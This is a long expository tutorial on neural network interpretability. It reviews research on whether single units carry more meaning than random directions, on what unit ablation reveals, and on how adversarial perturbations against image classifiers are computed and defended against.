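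How well concepts line up with units also depends on training. In Bau and colleagues' experiments, three AlexNets trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the alignment isn't an accident of one training run. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy stayed at about 50%. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, but this is an intuition they did not test.

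### Why ReLU makes the axes special

ReLU acts on each unit's sum separately, which sets the directions e_i apart from others, although the 2013 comparison treats e_i as one direction among many. As in the toy layer, rotating a layer's sums before ReLU and rotating them back afterwards can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the sums (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating them anticlockwise by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1).

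Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which transformations do pass through an activation function σ. They looked for invertible matrices A for which some other matrix B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

Adjusting the next layer's weights can compensate for an invertible linear change made to a layer's units before the activation function, provided that some invertible linear change after the activation function has the same effect. With no activation function, every invertible linear change meets this condition. With a sigmoid, only reordering the units does, while with ReLU the units can also be multiplied by positive numbers.

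The two-unit example shows why a 45-degree rotation fails. ReLU sends both (1, −1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0), so any B applied afterwards gives the same result for both. If we rotate the inputs first, ReLU outputs (1.41, 0) for the first and (0.71, 0.71) for the second, so no B can match both outputs.

Godfrey and colleagues also proved that the transformations ReLU allows are exactly those that map the set of positive unit axes onto itself. So someone who knew only these transformations could work out where the unit axes are.

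The effect of a rotation depends on whether it comes before or after ReLU. Network Dissection rotates a layer's activations, and the next layer can absorb the rotation if it begins with a weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues checked this by rotating the pooled output of conv5, freezing everything below it and retraining the fully connected layers above. Retraining raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. Godfrey and colleagues instead applied transformations before ReLU in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then retrained the later layers. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random combinations of reordering and rescaling did.

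Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, suggest one reason why a special axis might also be a meaningful one. When an input gives only one unit a positive sum, as (1, −1) does, that unit alone represents the input after ReLU. They predicted that units that are often active alone would be easier to interpret. In one layer of a ResNet-50, units whose activity rose and fell with that of the other units scored lower on interpretability, which fits the prediction but is only a correlation.

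Experiments that change the activation function give better evidence that it causes the alignment. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) used activation functions whose special directions can point away from the unit axes, and found that representations tended to line up with the function's directions. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) notes that other factors, such as normalisation and the optimiser, can also favour particular directions. Neither result shows whether the favoured directions match human concepts.

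### Rotating layers without an activation function

If ReLU is why units match concepts better than mixtures do, the advantage should disappear in a layer without it. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks each add their result to their input and then apply ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 without the ReLU after each addition. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function at that point.

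Godfrey and colleagues found that as the rotation increased, the fraction of interpretable units fell in the standard ResNet-50, stayed level in the modified ResNet-50, and rose in the ConvNeXt. The result for the standard network also answers a possible objection to the original test, which counted unique detectors. That count could fall simply because many rotated directions match the same concept, but the fraction of interpretable units would not fall for that reason.

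The comparison between networks calls for caution because both networks without ReLU had far fewer detectors from the start, which left less room for a drop. A low starting point is also what we would expect, though, if ReLU caused the alignment. The networks differed in other ways too. Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified ResNet-50 themselves but used existing weights for the other two, and the ConvNeXt has a different architecture. They also found that the share of interpretable units inside the residual blocks tended to increase with rotation, which they call surprising and don't explain.

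So the activation function probably plays a large part, but having one somewhere in the network isn't enough to make every layer's units more meaningful than random directions. This may also explain the result for BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied final-layer vectors, which come from a sum followed by normalisation, with no ReLU-like function applied to the result. There was less reason to expect single neurons to do better than random directions there than in conv5 of AlexNet.

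### What is left of the 2013 claim

Szegedy and colleagues were right that random directions can have coherent top images, so coherent top images don't show that a unit is special. Their stronger claim, that there is no distinction between units and random mixtures of them, is wrong for conv5 of AlexNet and the block outputs of a standard ResNet-50, if meaning is measured by how well a direction matches named concepts. The whole space does hold the information in one sense, because a rotation after ReLU loses nothing that the next layer could use. Some scores for comparing whole layers are unaffected by rotations for this reason.

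Units can carry more meaning than random directions without being the best directions to study, because a random mixture of 256 units is a weak baseline. Bau and colleagues themselves cite earlier findings that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units.

Klindt and colleagues looked for better directions in a 256-neuron early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They clustered the layer's activations and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by the average similarity of its five top images, using an automatic measure of how alike two images look. On a separate task, this measure agreed moderately well with human choices for early layers.

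The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons. They were also easier to predict in an automated version of the task that Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people, even when the images came from the middle of the activation range. Klindt and colleagues also added the activations of every pair of neurons. Most sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, but a sizable minority scored higher.

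These results suggest that some mixtures are easier to interpret than any single unit involved. However, the method favours the cluster directions to some extent, because it finds groups of similar representations and then gives higher scores to directions whose top images are similar. The 2013 comparison had a similar weakness. The cluster directions also had an advantage over neurons in an untrained network, so training can't be the only source of that advantage. Training did change what the directions captured. In the untrained network, colour best predicted which images would activate a direction, but after training the class of the image became more useful.

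Network Dissection avoids this problem by comparing activations with labels that people assigned independently, but it can only find concepts on its list, so a unit without a label may still have a clear meaning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the corner of a room, which Broden has no label for. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would get a low IoU for "chair" and might not count as a detector. The method also misses any concept that several units represent jointly, because it scores one unit at a time.

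The limited vocabulary probably doesn't explain the result of the rotation test, since the list of concepts was the same before and after rotation. It could explain the result only if random mixtures of units were much more likely than single units to match concepts missing from Broden, and there is no obvious reason why they would be. But because the list is limited, the test shows only that, in some layers, units are much better than random directions at matching concepts that people have named. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the network relies on these concepts.

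## Switching units off

A unit that responds to beds may have no influence on whether the network recognises a bedroom. Researchers test this by ablating the unit, which means fixing its activation so that it no longer depends on the input, and then measuring how much worse the network performs. In 2018 this test led to a dispute over whether the units that look most meaningful affect the network's performance at all.

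### How an ablation works

1. Measure the trained network's loss or accuracy on a set of images.
2. Choose a unit.
3. Fix the unit's activation at zero, or at its average over the dataset, for every image. Leave the weights alone and don't retrain.
4. Measure the loss or accuracy again. The change is the unit's importance.

In cumulative ablation, the researcher keeps removing units without restoring the earlier ones, and plots accuracy against the number removed.

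The value chosen in step 3 can change the result. In the toy network from the first section, unit A's activation is the score for "left" and unit B's is the score for "right". The left-bright and right-bright images each have a loss of about 0.24. Fixing unit A at zero raises the loss on the left-bright image to 0.69 but doesn't change the loss on the right-bright image, where unit A was already at zero. Fixing it at 0.65, its mean over the two images, raises the loss on both to 0.42. The loss on the right-bright image rises because its score for "left" is now 0.65 instead of zero.

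In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call this kind of damage spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the unit carried. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested large components of the language model GPT-2-small on sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean, so most of the damage from zeroing a component came from the choice of zero.

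*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that, in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean activation. This is probably because a ReLU unit normally outputs zero when the pattern it detects is absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for components of language models.

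The results of cumulative ablation also depend on the order in which neurons are removed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two networks that do modular addition, one with the computation concentrated in a few neurons and one with it spread evenly. When the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights were removed first, the concentrated network stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the distributed network. The distributed network looked more robust when the neurons with the largest outgoing weights were removed first.

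### Selectivity and average accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether the units that respond mostly to one class are the ones a network depends on. They gave each unit a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. An informative unit can have a low index. For example, a unit that outputs 1 for five of ten classes and 0 for the rest perfectly separates the two groups, but its index is only about 0.38.

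Morcos and colleagues studied a fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also trained versions on labels partly or wholly shuffled between images, because a network can only memorise shuffled labels. Accuracy on the training images fell faster under cumulative ablation in the networks trained on shuffled labels. They had expected this, reasoning that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing units at random is more likely to reduce its accuracy.

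Networks that depend heavily on single units also tend to generalise worse when trained without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much its removal would harm the network. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in test loss after removal was 0.095, close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

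Morcos and colleagues concluded that it may be misleading to study a network through its highly selective units, or through the inputs that activation maximisation produces for single units. They acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not hold for units selective for a feature such as a curve.

### Damage to particular classes

Average accuracy over many classes can hide large drops in a few. If a network with 365 equally common classes stopped recognising one of them altogether, it would lose at most 0.27 percentage points of overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018).

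Removing a unit that responded to beds from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places365 lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10%.

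Judging a unit by the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates its importance, because some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's axes and removing random directions instead of units. The worst-hit class, selected in the same way, lost less than when they removed units. The damage was also partly predictable. A simple classifier, given only how well a unit matched labelled concepts, correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38.67% of units in networks it had not been trained on.

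Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that switching off more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. But switching off those same units reduced accuracy more on the worst-hit class, so it was a mistake to infer from the average that selective units are unimportant.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) questions how much a network relies on the units that match a concept. It puts the typical loss for a class at around 8% when units are switched off. It also reports that up to 37 units in one ResNet match the concept "airplane", and predicts that removing all 37 would probably only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes.

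Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28% on average after five removals and by more than 40% after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, went further with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on Places365. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by the damage each did to that class when removed. They ranked units on training images and measured accuracy on new ones, which avoids rewarding lucky choices. These are the results for ski resorts:

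| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Network Dissection had labelled the four most important units as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. The other classes behaved similarly. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

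This result is much better evidence for the labels than a high overlap score, because the network gets worse at the scenes where the labelled objects matter when these units are switched off. However, Bau and colleagues chose these units because switching them off hurt the network's performance, so the experiment doesn't show that every unit with a clear label is important.

Similar results have come from other kinds of network. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in an audio model affected how well it classified genres, while switching off random neurons did not. Some neurons also matter for overall performance. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), zeroing 2,672 of the 36,864 feed-forward neurons in Pythia-160M, a small language model, harmed its predictions far more than zeroing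 the same number of other neurons from the same layers. The 2,672 neurons had close counterparts in GPT-2.

### Why removing a unit may show nothing

A unit can contribute to an answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose two units each output 1 for a photograph of a dog. The network adds them to get a "dog" score of 2, and its "cat" score is 0.5. Removing one unit lowers the "dog" score to 1, which is still higher than the "cat" score. If both are removed, the "dog" score falls to 0 and the answer becomes "cat". Testing the units one at a time would therefore show no drop in accuracy for either. But removing either one would raise the loss from about 0.20 to 0.47, so measuring the loss can reveal contributions that don't show up in accuracy.

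Units can also matter without being selective. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) give the example of two on-off units and two classes, where an image belongs to the first class if exactly one unit is on. Either unit alone may reveal nothing about the class, but the two together determine it.

Amjad and colleagues measured redundancy in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative units in its fourth hidden layer before the network could no longer classify images, even though 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy.

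Amjad and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the weak or negative correlations that Morcos and colleagues had found. Units in the first layer tend to be unselective but important, because all later layers depend on them. Units in deeper layers are more selective but also more redundant. Analyzing all the layers together can therefore make selectivity look useless or harmful, even if the more selective units within each layer matter more. When Amjad and colleagues removed many units at once from single layers of their ReLU networks, they did find that selective units mattered more.

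This can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer and still found it negative in early layers. Batch normalisation may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and importance in networks that had it.

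Dropout, a common training technique, can encourage redundancy. It switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, and storing copies of the same information makes the loss of those units less harmful. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the share of units removed passed the dropout fraction, after which accuracy fell quickly.

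Removing several units together can help detect redundancy, but the result needs careful interpretation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. It reports that removing two related features had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and that the ratio for three features was 0.59. The paper calls this redundancy. But if either of two features could do the job alone, removing both should do more damage than the sum. A ratio below 1 could also arise if the computation needs both features, since removing the first would already break it.

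In language models, other components sometimes seem to take over after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer, which moves information between words, caused another layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such compensation is already present before the ablation. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score of the correct answer, and a later "counterweight" responds to it by subtracting 2. Removing the neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The counterweight is following the same rule as before, even though the smaller drop makes it look as if the network has repaired itself.

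They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict, E(λ), and fitted a straight line:

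E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the component's contribution at λ = 0, where the neurons' signal doesn't distinguish true from false. The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. Straight lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values well, whereas a component that switched on only after serious damage would produce a bend. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. That proportion may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

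### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit that the rest of the network has learned to work with. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the loss during training:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The average covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective.

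Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 could lose 60% of its selectivity with no drop in accuracy, and about 95% with a drop of roughly 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried.

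The penalty could move selectivity from single units to mixtures of units instead of removing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the mixtures with the highest selectivity. Stronger penalties also reduced the selectivity of these mixtures, but had little effect in the last two convolutional layers, so much of the selectivity near the output may have survived in mixtures.

These experiments show that image classifiers can do without most of their class selectivity, but a unit with low class selectivity may still have a clear meaning. A snow detector, for example, may have low class selectivity because it helps to recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. Bau and colleagues found that the units in VGG-16 that matched concepts best were the ones important to many classes.

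It is odd that networks develop class-selective units if they can work without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training set) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Removing selective units from the early and intermediate layers generally did more damage during these first few epochs than later in training, though still less than removing random units. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

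A strong penalty on selectivity in the early and intermediate layers impaired learning if it applied from the start of training, but if it began after the first epoch or later, the network did almost as well as one with no penalty. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in these layers are left over from a brief period when the network needed them. They suggest that the network is close to linear during that period, so later layers can use class information from early layers as a shortcut, but they haven't established this.

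Ranadive and colleagues also found that strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs made the network much worse. Some of the harm from the early penalty could therefore come from disturbing the network at a fragile stage, whether the disturbance raises or lowers selectivity.

### What ablation can establish

If ablating a unit lowers accuracy on a class, the network probably uses that unit's signal for the class, unless the replacement value caused the drop. If accuracy stays the same, the unit may be unimportant, or another unit may duplicate its signal or offset its effect.

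Neither result shows whether activating the unit would be enough to produce the effect. Bau and colleagues tested this in a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produced images of churches instead of classifying images. Removing 20 units that matched trees reduced the area of trees in its images by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. Forcing 20 "door" units on could add a door to a building but almost never to a tree or the sky, so the effect also depends on the rest of the network.

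Ablating single units also can't show that units are the best way to divide a network into parts. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos propose testing this directly by removing a unit selective for a feature such as curves, separately removing a mixture of units that is selective for the same feature, and comparing how much each removal harms performance on images of round objects. If removing the mixture did more harm, the network would be relying more on the mixture than on the unit. The rotation experiment by Zhou and colleagues compared units only with random mixtures, which is a much weaker test.

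## How an adversarial perturbation is computed and why it can be small

Unlike ablation, which changes the network, an adversarial attack changes the image. A poor search for the smallest change that makes the answer wrong may miss it, which would make the network look more robust than it is.

### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label l for an image x with m pixels and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

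minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f gives the network's label for an image, and the second constraint keeps every pixel between black and white. The first constraint is hard to work with, because a label changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is low when the network gives the image the wrong label l with high confidence. The number c sets how heavily distortion counts against this. The search works as follows:

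1. Pick a value of c.
2. Minimise the expression with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves and keeps each variable within set limits.
3. Check whether the network labels x + r as l.
4. Try other values of c and keep the smallest r that works.

A larger c penalizes the size of the change more heavily, so the smallest change comes from the largest c that still produces the wrong label. The paper asks for the minimum c, which seems to be a slip. The method would find the smallest possible change if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima). A neural network's loss isn't convex, so an even smaller change may exist.

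On MNIST, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel was enough to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. With 200 units per layer, the distortion needed was 0.065. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 photographs was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random noise caused far fewer errors. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, the two MNIST networks misclassified only 5.0% and 4.3% of images. Accuracy was still 51% on digits with noise of standard deviation 1, which are hardly readable, though Szegedy and colleagues don't specify which network they used.

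"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested that adversarial images might form "pockets" of extremely low probability that lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. This would explain why random noise rarely produces adversarial images, but not why training would create the pockets.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples don't require anything so intricate. A weighted sum of many pixels is enough. If w is a list of n weights and η is a change to the image, then

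w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the change that raises the weighted sum most is η = ε sign(w), which brightens each pixel with a positive weight by ε and dims each pixel with a negative weight by ε. The sum then rises by ε times the total absolute value of the weights, or εmn for n weights with average absolute value m.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose each weight has magnitude 0.1 and each pixel changes by ε = 0.1. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each pixel adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the weighted sum, which rises by 7.84. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum typically moves by only 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. The aligned change has 28 times the effect, although both change every pixel by the same amount. With four times as many pixels, it would have 56 times the effect.

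The same calculation roughly accounts for the noise results. In a linear classifier with 784 inputs, noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.7 to shift the sum as much as a perfectly aligned change of 0.06 per pixel. Even then, it would push the sum in the wrong direction only half the time.

A deep network isn't linear, but its loss may be close to linear near a given image. ReLU networks are built from linear pieces, and researchers usually tune sigmoid networks to stay in the nearly straight middle part of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the weights with the input gradient of the loss J:

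η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient computation per image, whereas L-BFGS needs many.

The three-pixel network from the first section shows why the number of pixels matters. For the image (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the method dims the first two pixels and brightens the third. Because there are only three pixels, each has to change by a large amount, ε = 0.4, before the two class scores become equal. The image is then (0.5, 0.1, 0.5).

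With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method gave a softmax classifier with no hidden layers an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. The MNIST perturbation is large, about four times the distortion per pixel that L-BFGS needed on the 2013 networks. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a change of 0.25 doesn't erase that difference.

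High error rates from such large steps are only modest evidence for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it more directly by varying ε and tracking the class scores of a maxout network. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the network gave wrong answers over long unbroken ranges of ε, which would be unlikely if adversarial examples occurred only in tiny pockets. They also tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a particular point. It got 55.4% of the perturbed digits wrong, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. They could not train deeper versions to be both accurate and resistant to the perturbations.

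### Stepping to the nearest decision boundary

The fast gradient sign method quickly finds a direction in which to change an image but doesn't determine how far to go. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the shortest step to a decision boundary, the set of images where two classes tie for the highest score.

For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is flat and the shortest route to it is perpendicular:

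r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest step from an image x to the boundary has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. With more classes, the distance to the boundary between the current class and class k is |f_k(x) − f_current(x)| / ‖w_k − w_current‖, and the attack moves the image to the nearest boundary. For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the scores with linear approximations at the current image, steps to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

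DeepFool can also miss the smallest change. In the three-pixel network, the score for "left" is 1.3 higher than the score for "right", and the gradient of the difference is (1, 1, −1). The first step is therefore (−0.43, −0.43, 0.43), which has length 0.75. It changes the label, so the search stops. But the change (−0.4, 0, 0.4), which has length 0.57, makes the image a uniform grey, which is on the boundary. DeepFool misses this shorter change because unit B is off at the starting image and contributes nothing to the gradient.

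Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by that of the image and averaged the results:

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional (LeNet), MNIST | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 12% | 39% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | not reported | 4.7% |

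The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, which controls the largest change to any pixel rather than the L2 norm. It also used a single ε for each network, large enough to fool it on 90% of images, while DeepFool adjusted its step to each image. DeepFool's advantage over L-BFGS was mostly speed. On the convolutional MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds.

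### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

If the aim is to do the most damage within a fixed budget, an attacker can take several small gradient steps instead of one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random image within the budget, so that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.
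2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Change each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any pixel that is now outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The loss has many local maxima, so PGD could end at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. Isolated images with a much higher loss could still exist, and the experiment would probably miss them.

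Adversarial training uses such attacks to make a network more robust. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This nests the attack inside the training problem. Each training step attacks the current network, computes the loss gradient with respect to the weights on the perturbed images, and updates the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, descending this gradient lowers the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum. ReLU networks are not fully smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

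| | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, fast gradient sign attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training, strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

For adversarial training to make a network robust, the attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mixture of ordinary and fast gradient sign images, which lowered its error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on two types of random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation budget was large, networks trained against the one-step attack learned to recognise its narrow range of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD. The maxout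 network was therefore probably less robust than its 17.9% error rate suggests.

The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

### Whether linearity is enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear explanation ignores the size of the original sum, w·x. Adding pixels increases w·η, but it can increase w·x just as much, and then the perturbation needed per pixel stays the same.

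They tested this by training one linear classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s in 28-by-28 images and another to do so in the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test images required a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these norms by the square root of the number of pixels gives about 0.16 and 0.155, so having 51 times as many pixels barely reduced the change needed per pixel.

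They also constructed two classes of 100-by-100 images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights every pixel in the right half about equally. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person couldn't classify the resulting image either.

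Whether a small perturbation is enough therefore depends on how closely the images line up with the weights, not only on high dimension and linearity. In the black-and-white example, the difference between the classes lines up with the weights perfectly, so it grows as fast as the attacker's influence as pixels are added. Suppose instead that the pixels are +1 or −1 at random and the weights are still of size 0.1. With 784 pixels, the sum w·x is typically about 2.8, and an aligned change of 0.036 per pixel cancels it. With 40,000 pixels, the sum is typically about 20, and a change of 0.005 per pixel is enough.

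Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved a result of this kind for fully connected networks with random weights, as they are before training. For any fixed image of a standard length, a step along the gradient changes the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of inputs and hidden units grows, while the length of the step relative to the image approaches zero.

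In the paper's two-layer network, the output and its gradient typically both have size around 1, while an image with d inputs has length √d. A step whose length barely grows with d is enough to reverse the output, so the step's length relative to the image shrinks at a rate close to 1/√d as d grows. Earlier proofs limited the network's width, while this proof allows any width and many activation functions. It also requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction from the image.

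This proof strongly supports a version of the linear explanation, since an untrained network can't have overfitted its data. However, a random network's answers are meaningless, so the proof doesn't show why training fails to remove the weakness.

### How training can tilt a boundary

Tanay and Griffin proposed an explanation of how training could leave a network vulnerable to small perturbations. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Training images barely differ along the low-variance directions, so a decision boundary can tilt towards them with little effect on accuracy.

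Suppose that two classes are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A boundary perpendicular to the first axis is at a distance of 1 from each. If the boundary tilts by an angle θ towards the first axis, it still separates the classes, but the distance shrinks to cos θ, which is 0.16 at 81 degrees. Tanay and Griffin calculated that increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changed the label of only 0.2% of points in Gaussian data whose variance along the second axis was a millionth of that along the first.

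Because the boundary is tilted, a change unrelated to the true classes can also flip the predicted label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) shows that, in the linear case, a change leaves the true class score untouched only if it is perpendicular to the true weights, which in the example means moving only along the second axis. To change its predicted label this way, a point must move 6.3 units when the tilt is 9 degrees, but only 0.16 units when the tilt is 81 degrees.

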